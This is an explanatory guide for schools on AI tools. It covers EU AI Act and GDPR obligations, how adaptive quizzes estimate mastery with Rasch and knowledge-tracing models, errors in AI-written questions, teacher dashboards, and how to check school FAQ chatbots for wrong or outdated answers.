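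Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This applies to public bodies and to private bodies that provide public services, which can include private schools. The school must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The school then reports the result to the supervisory authority. Since the July amendment, a school can reuse the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire.

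Under Article 86, a student has the right to ask for a clear explanation if a school bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The school has to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Mr Brandt would have to know what the recommendation was based on and why he followed it, because saying that the system recommended it would not be enough.

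Article 50 applies to chatbots even when they aren't high-risk. The provider has to design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on these transparency duties on 20 July, shortly before the duties took effect on 2 August. A school that commissions its own FAQ chatbot and runs it under the school's name is probably the provider, so it would be responsible for the notice. Tilda could not have learned from such a notice that the handbook was out of date.

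### Scores that people merely follow

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a tool is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which all require safeguards, are for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A recital in the law's explanatory preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

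In December 2023, the Court of Justice greatly weakened the argument that a teacher's click takes a placement out of Article 22 because a person was involved. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had given a lender information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might be unable to get the score explained, because the lender would not know how it was calculated and the agency could claim that it had made no decision.

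SCHUFA was independent of the lender, but a school's supplier usually processes student data on the school's behalf, so the school would probably be responsible for both the score and the placement. Otherwise, the Court's reasoning applies well to schools. If teachers accept a tool's course levels for all 28 students every year without looking at anything else, the software may legally be making the decision. The Court did not set an acceptance rate at which this happens. A high rate is weak evidence that the software decided, since the tool may be good, but a short note on what else the teacher considered would help show that a person did.

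The effect also has to be significant. The choice of Tilda's next question doesn't affect her significantly, and two weeks in the wrong unit probably doesn't either, but a year in a lower course may well do so. The European Commission acknowledges that systems under point 3 may lead to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22.

Careful review by a teacher does not remove a tool's high-risk label under the AI Act, but it can change the legal position under the GDPR. Clicking to approve a result without really checking it may not.

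### Dates, literacy and the missing final version

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated that month (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

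The postponement covers Articles 14, 26 and 27. Article 86 keeps its August 2026 date, but it depends on the high-risk list, and the rule that gives the list legal effect is also postponed. A student who wants an explanation before December 2027 would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

Suppliers can keep selling any type and model they first sold before 2 December 2027 without meeting the new duties until they significantly change its design. A school could therefore buy a placement tool in 2029 to which the duties don't yet apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also points out. State schools probably count as public authorities in most countries. It is less clear when an update to an adaptive platform counts as a significant change in its design.

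The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers every AI system a school uses, including practice quizzes. It originally required schools to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission proposed removing this duty from providers and deployers, but Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker form. Schools must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An optional webinar might be enough for a practice quiz, but would hardly be enough for a placement tool once Article 26 applies, because the person overseeing the tool must have the necessary competence and training.

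The classification guidelines are late as well. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the draft came out three and a half months later. Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 23 July, after an extension, and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. By early December it had apparently not appeared. A school that signs a three-year contract for an adaptive platform this winter will still be using it in December 2027, so the contract should specify who does what if the final guidelines, or a court, classify the platform as high-risk.

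## Adaptive quizzes: how they estimate what a student knows, and how to check the estimate

Under the Commission's draft, a quiz that only picks practice questions is not high-risk, so the AI Act doesn't require its supplier to help teachers interpret the results. Mr Brandt has to decide for himself how far to trust the mastery estimate beside Tilda's name. This is easier if he knows how the software calculates a percentage from a few answers.

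Two methods are common for estimating what a student knows. The Rasch model puts students and questions on one scale so the software can match them. Bayesian knowledge tracing calculates the probability that a student has learned a particular skill.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. Only the gap between the two affects the chance of a correct answer:

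chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a student's ability equals a question's difficulty, she has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if her ability is one point above the difficulty and to 88% if it is two points above, and it falls to 27% if it is one point below.

The software starts with a rough estimate of a new student's ability and corrects it after each answer. One simple method, taken from chess ratings, makes a bigger correction when the result is more surprising. Suppose the software gives Tilda a 73% chance of solving an equation and multiplies the surprise by 0.4. A right answer adds 0.4 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.11, to her estimated ability, and a wrong one subtracts 0.4 × 0.73, or about 0.29. If she gets one answer wrong only because she missed the minus key, she needs nearly three right answers to make up for it.

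The same model helps the software choose questions. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, used a close relative of it that also allows some questions to separate stronger students from weaker ones more sharply than others. Without that addition, their formula for how much a question reveals about a student is P × (1 − P), where P is her chance of answering correctly. This is highest, at 0.25, when P is one half, so a quiz built purely for measurement would give every student questions that she gets right about half the time. A quiz built for practice may use easier questions so that students don't get discouraged. In both cases, teachers can learn little about a student from her percentage of correct answers, because the software picks questions that keep it steady.

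The formula also shows that a short quiz gives only a rough estimate of ability. The total information is the sum of P × (1 − P) over all the questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total. Five ideally chosen questions give a total of 1.25 and a standard error of 0.89. If Tilda's estimated ability then equals an equation's difficulty, the software would put her chance of solving it at 50%, but her true chance could easily be anywhere from 15% to 85%. After twenty such questions, the range is still 29% to 71%.

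### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing treats a skill as something a student either has or hasn't learned. The software needs four numbers for each skill, and the values here are only an example:

- initial knowledge, the chance that a student already has the skill: 0.3
- learning, the chance that she picks it up while working on a question: 0.1
- slip, the chance that she gets a question wrong although she has the skill: 0.1
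- guess, the chance that she gets it right without the skill: 0.25

Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out the calculation. If p is the current estimate, the software first revises it in the light of the answer:

after a right answer: p(1 − slip) / [p(1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess]

after a wrong answer: p × slip / [p × slip + (1 − p)(1 − guess)]

It then allows for learning by adding 0.1 times whatever separates the result from 1.

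Suppose 1,000 students start on linear equations and 300 of them already have the skill. Of those 300, 270 answer the first question correctly, and 175 of the other 700 guess the right answer. So 270 of the 445 right answers, or 61%, come from students who already had the skill. A tenth of the remaining 39% learn it from the question, which brings the estimated chance that a student who answered correctly now has the skill to 65%. A second right answer raises it to 88% and a third to 97%.

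If the software counts a skill as mastered at 95%, three right answers are enough. That assumes a guess rate of 0.25, which suits questions with four options. On a true/false question, half of the students who don't have the skill will guess right, so the same three answers justify much less confidence.

| Guess rate in the calculation | Start | One right | Two right | Three right | What Mr Brandt sees |
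|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.97 | "Mastered", and the quiz moves on |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.81 | "In progress", and the quiz continues |

If the questions are true/false and the supplier has left the guess rate at 0.25, Mr Brandt sees the first row when the second is correct. Nothing on the dashboard looks wrong, so he would have to open the quiz, notice that every question has two options, and discount the result. With the right guess rate, a student would need six right answers in a row for the estimate to pass 95%.

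Suppliers usually fit the four numbers to the answers of earlier students. This doesn't guarantee good values because, as Pradhan and colleagues explain, quite different sets of numbers can fit the same answers equally well. Their software caps the guess and slip rates at 0.5 to rule out the more absurd fits. The values make a large difference to how far a wrong answer lowers the estimate. In their demonstration, with a guess rate of about 0.09 and a slip rate of about 0.04, a simulated student's first wrong answer cuts the estimate from 0.45 to 0.08. With the numbers above, the estimate only falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

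*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) notes that the standard version also applies the same slip, guess and learning rates to all students. This caused Tilda's problem on Monday. Suppose she answered right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. With a slip rate of 0.1, the software's estimate for her ends at 0.18. If it had allowed for the small keypad with a slip rate of 0.5, the same answers would have produced an estimate of 0.60. That is still far from mastery, but it is double the starting value and hardly a reason to send her back to first steps.

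### What the percentage refers to

A percentage on a dashboard may be the estimated chance that a student has mastered a skill or the predicted chance that she will answer the next question correctly. Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, used the second measure and counted a skill as acquired once the chance of a correct answer passed 80%. That threshold can't be compared directly with 95% mastery because the two figures are on different scales. With the example numbers, a student at 95% mastery has an 87% chance of answering the next question correctly, because she may slip, and an 80% chance of a correct answer corresponds to a mastery estimate of about 85%. Mr Brandt should ask the supplier which measure his dashboard shows.

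The teacher should also ask whether the estimate falls over time. The classic form of knowledge tracing leaves out forgetting, so a student whose estimate reached 97% in June still has an estimate of 97% in September.

Some newer products use neural networks instead. According to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), these predict answers considerably better, but a person can't interpret their internal state. Given the four numbers, a teacher can recalculate Tilda's 0.18 by hand, but not a neural network's estimate. The gain in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks, since Pradhan and colleagues cite comparisons in which the gap narrowed on several datasets once knowledge tracing allowed for forgetting. For a school that wants its teachers to check estimates, the older method seems the better choice unless the supplier can show a large gain in accuracy.

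### Signs of a bad estimate

Each of the common faults leaves some trace on a reasonably detailed dashboard, though each trace can also have an innocent explanation.

| Fault | Sign on the dashboard | What else could look like this |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Strong students miss the same question, often with the same answer | A hard question, or a topic the class hasn't reached |
| Guessing or hint abuse | Answers after a second or two, or a burst of hints before each answer | A fluent student who is simply fast |
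| Too few answers | A firm label after three to five answers | A student who really has learned the skill |
| Reading problem | Word problems wrong, bare equations right | Trouble turning a situation into an equation |
| Practice without mastery | Dozens of answers, and an estimate that stays low | Correct answers in a format the software rejects |

A wrong answer key does the most damage to students who know the material. After two right answers, a student's estimate is 0.88. If she answers the next question correctly but the key is wrong, her estimate falls to 0.55 instead of rising to 0.97.

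Answer keys were sometimes wrong before AI wrote quiz questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of language models on statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. Other questions with very low scores were hard or depended on an image, so a very low score is a reason to reread a question, not proof that its key is wrong.

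A teacher can look for the same pattern among students, but it is harder to see in an adaptive quiz because students get different questions, and only three or four in a class may get the faulty one. The supplier has thousands of answers to that question and can find the fault much more easily, so a school should ask whether the supplier checks for faulty questions.

Guessing matters most when questions have few options. On average, one in eight students who guess on three true/false questions will get them all right. If half of Mr Brandt's 28 students haven't learned the skill and guess, he can expect about two of them to be wrongly labelled "mastered" after three such questions. He can't identify these students from the percentage, but he may be able to from their response times. The European Commission lists the timing of interactions and key presses among the trace data that digital tools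 generate.

The Hechinger Report describes hint abuse as quickly clicking through many hints to solve a problem without thinking. If the software counts an answer copied from the last hint as correct, its estimate of what the student knows rises without any learning. Counting the answer as wrong lowers the estimate and gives more questions to a student who only wanted to finish early.

A reading problem is easy to mistake for a maths problem, because the software records only that the answer was wrong. Suppose a boy in Tilda's class solves 3x + 5 = 20 at once but fails when the same equation comes as a paragraph about concert tickets. If the platform files both questions under "linear equations", his estimate falls and he gets more equations, which he can already do. Mr Brandt could read one of the problems aloud to him. If he then solves it, he needs help with reading. (Whether such errors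 fall more heavily on some groups of students is hard to tell from one class.)

Researchers call practice without improvement wheel-spinning, a term that *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) traces to Beck and Gong. The software has no good response to it, because it can only offer more practice. The estimate can also be too high. With the example numbers, a student who gets everything wrong settles at about 0.12, because the calculation adds a little for learning after every question. From there, four right answers in a row take him past 0.95. If he guesses at a hundred questions with four options each, he has roughly a one-in-four chance of such a run. So a "mastered" label deserves more suspicion after a hundred answers than after ten.

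### Questions written by language models

Many teachers already make quizzes with AI, and suppliers can use it to fill question banks. The questions are now good enough that a teacher who reads ten will probably find nothing wrong.

Isley and colleagues gave AI-written exams to about 1,200 students in 71 college classes and, for comparison, questions from a standardised statistics exam to about 480 students in 20 classes. The AI-written questions were somewhat easier on average and separated strong students from weak ones slightly better. The comparison is rough because the groups studied different subjects and were not randomly assigned. The AI-written questions had also been through several rounds of automated criticism and a final check that removed any whose answer a second AI pass contradicted, steps that a teacher skips when copying the result of a single prompt.

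The most useful figure on wrong answer keys comes from a theory of computation course in Guangzhou in spring 2026. An AI system drafted the tests, another pass reviewed them and the instructor approved them. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that 10 of the 273 answer-key entries (3.7%) still needed a substantive correction after that approval, for problems such as a missing condition or faulty proof logic. This rate is a minimum, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The rate may well be lower for school maths, which is easier than proofs about computation. At 3.7%, a bank of 400 questions would contain about 15 faulty keys.

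The format of a question makes a large difference to how well AI can write it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, generated English questions for American school grades 1 to 12 and had an automated evaluator score them. In the final run of 9,074 questions, 97.8% passed, and multiple-choice questions did slightly better. Fill-in-the-blank questions were harder to get right. When five models wrote them under the same rules, pass rates ranged from 82.8% to 96.7%. The usual fault was in the list of accepted answers, which either left out good answers or included bad ones. Rules that reduced one error increased the other.

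These pass rates are less reliable than they look, because no student ever answered the questions, and three other AI judges who scored a sample agreed only weakly with the evaluator on which questions to reject. But the difference between formats appeared in all three judges' scores. A teacher short of time should check the fill-in questions first, especially any where a good student gave a sensible answer and got no credit.

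AI-written difficulty labels look worse than AI-written answer keys. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) collected 7,888 answers to 311 AI-written questions in two data science courses at Drexel University. The models had labelled each question easy, medium or hard, but the labels had almost no correlation with actual difficulty (0.06). Longer questions tended to get harder labels. Students made no mistakes on about 70% of the questions, which leaves little variation for any label to predict, so the true correlation could be higher. Even so, suppliers should test such labels on students before using them.

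In a Rasch-type quiz, an error in a question's difficulty causes an error in the estimate of the student's ability. For example, the AI might label a question as difficulty 1 when it is really −1. For a student with ability 0, the software then calculates a 27% chance of a correct answer, when her real chance is 73%. She will probably get it right, and the software will then raise its estimate of her ability by 0.29, instead of the 0.11 that the correct difficulty would give.

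The questions in a bank can also all be correct but cover a narrow range of tasks. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared maths problems from six language models with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum. By their measure of similarity in meaning, the models' problems were 41% to 112% more similar to each other than the human-written ones were. The models produced the most common kinds of task, such as plain computation, even more often than human authors did, and telling them to vary the problems mostly changed the wording. If every question asks Tilda to solve for x, a high estimate shows that she can do that, but not whether she could explain why 4(x + 3) isn't 4x + 3.

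Some platforms have a language model rewrite problems around a student's interests, such as football or music. According to *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (2026), the most common weaknesses in first drafts are unrealistic quantities and situations that students don't find believable. *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) reports that some research finds a heavier reading load in AI-written material. The extra reading might further lower the maths estimate of the boy who struggled with the concert tickets.

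Feedback after an answer can be wrong too. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), two coders read 2,389 AI comments on answers to statistics exam questions and found errors in 7% of them. The errors clustered on certain questions, with none on 13 of the 38 and more than 30 faulty comments on each of two others. A teacher who finds one bad comment should read the other comments on the same question before sampling elsewhere.

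### Three checks that take a few minutes

The simplest check is for teachers to answer some of the questions themselves before looking at the answer key. *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (2026), a guide to a quiz prototype that drafts questions from teaching documents, recommends reviewing the learning objective, the key, the wrong options and the source passage together. The guide explains that a question can quote a real sentence from the textbook and still have the wrong key. A teacher who checks only that the quotation is real would approve that question.

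A random sample helps a teacher judge a question bank but is a poor way to find and fix its errors. If 4% of the answer keys are wrong, twenty questions picked at random have a 56% chance of including at least one wrong key, and fifty have an 87% chance. Even if all twenty are correct, up to 14% of the bank could still be faulty. Mr Brandt would do better to spend most of his twenty checks on suspicious cases, such as fill-in questions and those his best students missed.

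When an estimate is surprising, the teacher can ask the student to explain one of her answers. Tilda's questions were fine, so checking them wouldn't have helped, but if Mr Brandt shows her an equation she got wrong and asks how she solved it, she will work it through, reach −4, and see that she typed 4. A student who guessed a right answer can't explain it, and one who copied it from a hint usually can't either. The conversation takes about a minute per student, or half an hour for a whole class, so it makes sense to keep it for students whose estimate doesn't fit what the teacher has seen in lessons.

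A short paper task lets a teacher check the whole class at once. Even a few questions are informative, because students can rarely guess the solution of an equation without options to choose from. Suppose the guess rate on paper is 0.05 and the slip rate is 0.1. If Tilda solves two equations on paper, her estimate should rise from 0.18 to about 0.99. This calculation assumes that the paper questions test the same skill as the quiz, so the teacher should take them from the same unit.

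The paper task also tests the software. If 20 students are labelled "mastered" at 95% or more, the software's estimates imply that only about one of them lacks the skill. If five of them can't solve the equations a few days later, the software's guess rate is probably too low, or the students have forgotten what they learned. Mr Brandt should then distrust all 20 labels, including those of the students who did well.

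### Teachers with live information

These checks take place after the quiz. In class, a live dashboard can tell a teacher whom to visit while students are still working.

In the best-known experiment, from 2018, Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University and two colleagues built smart glasses that showed teachers an icon above each student's head when the student was idle, abusing hints or getting stuck. According to The Hechinger Report, seventh and eighth graders in 18 classrooms used maths software for a week during the trial. Some teachers wore the full glasses, some wore none, and a third group wore glasses that lacked the analytics and only let them look at a student's screen from a distance.

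Students learned most when their teachers had the full glasses, and low-achieving students benefited especially. Tes reports that the information appeared to shift teachers' time towards students who had started with lower attainment. But more than half of the gain also appeared with the limited glasses, so the analytics accounted for only part of it. Students tried to trick the software less often when they saw the glasses, whether or not the analytics were on. Holstein expected this effect to fade as the novelty wore off, and advised schools against taking the result as a reason to monitor students more. The results cover only one week, and the unusual headgear may itself have affected how students behaved.

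Evidence from ordinary use is less encouraging. Jin and colleagues analysed 1.4 million student actions in MATHia, an American maths tutoring system, from 339 students in 14 classes during the 2022–23 school year. Teachers had a live dashboard with a button to record that they had helped a student. They recorded help in 364 of 9,565 student sessions, or about one in 26. The true figure must be higher, because teachers surely forgot to press the button at times. But the researchers had picked classes whose teachers used it relatively often.

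Teachers tended to help the same students repeatedly. Students who had been helped before got help again in 6.8% of their sessions, compared with 2.6% for other students, and the pattern held after the researchers controlled for idleness and class size. In interviews with nine other teachers, the usual priorities were students who were idle or misusing the software. The log data partly support this. Teachers were more likely to help a student who was idle in that session, but slightly less likely to help one who had been idle in the previous session.

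Students who received help tended to learn more in that session, but the researchers found no sign that they acquired more skills in the next one. The help may still have been useful, because teachers visit students who are struggling, and those students might have done worse without it. The finding suggests keeping a note of which students have had no visit for two weeks, since a dashboard that shows only current activity won't bring up a quiet student who was idle in an earlier session.

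Both studies measured whom teachers helped or how much students learned. Neither tested whether a teacher with live information notices that an estimate is wrong. A dashboard could make such errors harder to notice, because a teacher who sees a false "mastered" label will go to help someone else. With an alert for "struggle", the teacher at least goes to the student's desk, where the real cause may be visible.

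A longer trial of the glasses was due in 2020, but the pandemic closed schools. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a new grant of almost $2 million to Carnegie Mellon to develop and pilot such a tool. The grant runs until June 2027.

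## Chatbots: where wrong answers come from, and how to review them

When a mastery estimate looks odd, Mr Brandt can open the answers behind it. A chatbot's reply has fewer signs of error, because a wrong deadline reads as smoothly as a right one. It helps to know where in the process a reply can go wrong.

### From question to answer

Suppose Jonas, a classmate of Tilda's, asks the school's FAQ chatbot whether he can hand in his science report late. The software has already cut the school's documents into short passages and converted each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts Jonas's question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then sends a language model the question, the retrieved passages and an instruction to answer only from those passages.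 The model writes the reply, and many products add a link to the source.

| What goes wrong | What Jonas reads | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The document is outdated | Last year's rule on late work | Whoever is responsible for the rule |
| The software retrieves the wrong passage | The rule for English coursework | Anyone who opens the source |
| The passage doesn't support the answer | "Two days with a parent's note", when the passage only says to ask the teacher | Anyone who compares the reply with the source |
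| A general rule meets an exception | "No", although his learning support plan gives him extra time | Someone who knows Jonas |
| The question needed a person | A rule about deadlines, when he is late because of trouble at home | Someone who talks to him |

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller classification and a collection of wrong answers labelled by type. For a school, the last column probably matters most, because a reviewer who has only the reply and its source can't see that the source is old or that Jonas is an exception.

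### A college president who had left

The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) describes errors chatbots make when nobody keeps their sources current. When reporters asked East Los Angeles College's chatbot who the college's president was, it named Alberto Román, who had left the post the year before to become chancellor of the district. It also gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office. Fresno City College's chatbot often failed to direct students to the right office, and it gave accurate information about free food on campus only when the question contained a typo. A student had found this by accident, and the reporters repeatedly reproduced it.

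Even fixed answers that someone has checked beforehand go out of date. The Los Angeles chatbot draws on a library of common questions that staff maintain by hand and review at least once or twice a year. If a president leaves just after a review, the wrong name can stay up for six months or more. The district's colleges average 5,000 to 7,000 chatbot interactions a month. The problem remains even though the district has approved about $3.8 million in chatbot contracts running to 2029.

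Santa Monica College's chatbot did better in the same tests. It generates answers from the college's website, which staff regularly update, and costs $57,000 a year. But its first answer to reporters about mental health counselling left out the campus centre that provides it. In March, the Los Angeles district was planning to switch to a system that also generates answers. This should help with questions that nobody thought to put in the library, but the chatbot will still give the old president's name if the web page does.

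### How often each step fails

Recent tests at universities give some idea of the error rates, though none took place in a school. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot they built at MacEwan University in Canada to answer questions about postponing exams. Its documents contained the answers to 36 of the test questions. The right passage came first for 24 of these, and for 4 it was not among the six passages the software retrieved. The collection had only ten passages, so choosing six at random would have included the right one 73% of the time. A school collection with hundreds of passages is harder to search.

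Finding something relevant is also easier than finding the whole answer. Torkian and Zhou (2026) report in *Carolina Guide* that their chatbot for the University of South Carolina ranked a relevant passage first for 89 of 90 questions. But only 12 of the questions brought up a passage that an experienced adviser gave the top rating. They also wrote the test questions while still tuning the system, which tends to inflate the result.

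Three people scored JAMN Bot's answers to all 43 test questions on a scale from 0 to 2. The answers averaged 1.63 for whether the documents supported them and 1.24 for whether they were correct. These averages can't be converted into a share of wrong answers, because the same average can come from many half-right answers or a few completely wrong ones. On the ten questions about the exam rules, every answer got full marks for support but the average for correctness was only 1.37, since an answer can fully match the documents and still leave out what the student needed.

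The scorers also found support much easier to judge than correctness. They agreed unanimously on support for 35 of 39 answers, but on correctness for only 24 of 43. A teacher who compares replies with their sources will therefore work quickly and confidently but miss some of the errors that matter.

Exceptions cause the most trouble. For *hoBIT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,800 questions for a Korea University chatbot, deliberately leaving out details that the answers depend on, such as the student's department and year of admission. An ordinary search by meaning ranked the right source among its top ten passages for only 5% of the questions. This rose to 78% when the software first asked for the missing details, and to 98% when it had the student's complete profile from the start. Because the omissions were deliberate, the 5% figure is weak evidence about everyday use, but real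 students also omit details, and Jonas won't mention his support plan if he doesn't know that it matters.

A better language model solves only part of this problem. When Farinas and colleagues gave seven models the same passages, average combined scores for support and correctness ranged from 1.17 for the smallest to 1.83 for the best, GPT-5.4. One large model scored below a much smaller one, apparently because it added material that wasn't in the passages. No model can reliably report a school's rule if the search didn't find it.

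### Owners and expiry dates

The easiest control is to decide which sources the chatbot may use and who keeps them current. In Carolina Guide, each department publishes its own documents. The search excludes drafts, every published document has a version number and the term in which it takes effect, and a log records all changes. hoBIT's developers remove expired notices and rank newer ones higher, using a score that halves every 90 days.

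Ninety days is far too slow for homework. A school could give each source a named owner and an expiry date, after which the software stops using the source unless the owner renews it. If the owner forgets, the chatbot declines to answer instead of giving students an outdated rule. This is usually the better mistake because it sends students to a person.

An expiry date wouldn't have helped Tilda, though, because the handbook was still in force and only one line in it was wrong. Whoever can change a fact should own it. A science teacher who has to ask the office to edit a handbook often won't bother, so it would be better for the chatbot to read deadlines from the calendar where she already sets them.

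### Refusing, and handing over to a person

Many chatbots have a rule to refuse when no passage is similar enough to the question. This rule fails if the similarity threshold is too low. JAMN Bot required a similarity of 0.3, but the lowest that Farinas and colleagues observed was 0.505, so every search returned six passages, even for questions outside the chatbot's scope. The rule therefore never triggered, although the language model could still decline to answer. A teacher can test this in a minute by asking the chatbot about something that the school's documents don't cover.

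Other rules block whole topics. Carolina Guide is meant to refuse to recommend courses, speculate about how the university will decide a case, or handle personal data. It refused 12 of 14 such requests, but with so few questions, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. In one of the two failures, it answered a question about the Aiken campus with material from the Columbia campus. It also failed to answer one of 15 harmless questions, and a school that tightens its rules should expect more such failures.

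What a chatbot does after refusing a question matters as much as the refusal. Queen's University's *Chatbots at Queen's* says that its chatbots apologise when they find nothing, and suggests that students whose questions still aren't understood look up the department's contact details on its website. It also says the chatbots can't handle emergencies or give academic, legal, medical or mental health advice. A fourteen-year-old may well give up rather than look for contact details, so a school's chatbot should name the person to ask and, ideally, forward the question.

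| Kind of question | What the chatbot does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A date or rule in a current source | Answers, with a link and the date of the source | Nobody |
| Nothing in a current source | Says so and names the right person | The owner of that topic |
| The answer depends on the student | Gives the general rule, mentions that exceptions exist and forwards the question | Class teacher |
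| Health, safety or distress | Writes no answer of its own, but shows a contact immediately | The member of staff responsible for child protection |

Refusals also show a school what its documents lack. *Marcel* (Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues, 2025) describes a university admissions chatbot that ran for two weeks with 27 users. The questions it declined to answer pointed to gaps in the university's web pages. The chatbot had trouble with follow-up questions whose meaning depends on earlier messages, such as "and for the second one?"

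### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the chatbot gave 300 answers last month. A reviewer checks 60 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If 5% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, each answer would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance of drawing 60 right answers would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would still pass this check about once in 22 attempts, and one that is wrong 2% of the time would pass in 30% of attempts. By the usual 95% standard, the reviewer can rule out error rates above roughly 5%, but not a rate of 4% or 5%. When a sample contains no errors, the reviewer can estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of answers checked, which here gives 3/60, or 5%.

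Because the reviewer read a fifth of that month's log, the limit for the month itself is slightly lower, at about 13 wrong answers out of 300, all of which would be among the 240 that nobody read. If the reviewer finds one mistake in the 60, the limit for the chatbot's error rate rises to nearly 8%. To lower that limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to read about 300 answers and find no mistakes, which at a minute each would take five hours instead of one.

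Published results need the same caution about small samples. When Torkian and Zhou made their chatbot cite at least one source, two reviewers found no unsupported claims in 20 answers, compared with 2 in 20 without the requirement. The true error rate with the requirement could still be as high as 14%, as it could when a sample of 20 quiz questions contains no errors. The difference between 0 and 2 could also easily be due to chance, as Torkian and Zhou acknowledge.

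The sample has to be random, since the first 60 answers of the month might all come from one Monday. A random sample can still miss a mistake that affects many students, such as a wrong line in the handbook that produces the same wrong answer for everyone who asks about it. Sorting the log by source as well can help catch such mistakes. If the 300 answers came from 40 passages, the owners can compare those passages with the current rules, which checks all 300 answers for outdated information in less time than reviewing the sample. They still have to read the answers to find unsupported claims and missed exceptions.

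A second AI may help by reading the chatbot's log and picking out replies for a person to review, but a school shouldn't use its score as the error rate. When Farinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score JAMN Bot's answers for correctness, it gave them an average of 1.44, while people gave them 1.24. Its scores agreed better with people's when the answers came from a better-performing version of the chatbot.

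### Questions with known answers

A fixed set of test questions lets the school check the chatbot before students use it and after every change to the documents or the model, whereas a log only records what students happened to ask. Forty questions are enough to start, if the people responsible for the source documents write the correct answers.

The choice of questions matters more than the number. Kim and colleagues compared their topics with 3,058 entries from the existing chatbot's log and found that the topics covered 14 of the log's 15 categories. A school can compare its own topics with the questions its office already gets by email. The set should include some questions that the documents can't answer, some whose answers depend on the student, and a few with follow-ups or typing errors.

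A review should also cover every language the chatbot offers. The European Commission lists multilingual chatbots for families as an example of AI in schools. The Markup asked the East Los Angeles chatbot in Spanish whether enrolment required a Social Security number, and it gave directions for updating one. It started discussing financial aid when asked in English.

Whoever tests the chatbot should ask each question more than once, because its answers can vary. The school should also withhold a few test questions from whoever adjusts the system. Otherwise, the adjustments may improve the chatbot's test results without improving its answers to students.

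### A tutor behind every message

A tutoring chatbot is harder to check than an FAQ chatbot, because often no single passage contains the right reply, and students may learn less if the chatbot does the work for them. In a trial described by the University of Wollongong, SmartTest, a tutoring chatbot for law students, sometimes confirmed a wrong answer before giving the right one. Under identical conditions, it gave excellent feedback on one occasion and misleading feedback on another. The teachers who tested it had to assess its replies by hand and found the work labour-intensive.

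The most direct solution is for a person to approve every message. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this in five UK secondary schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025. Eedi is an online maths platform and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching, so both organisations were evaluating their own products.

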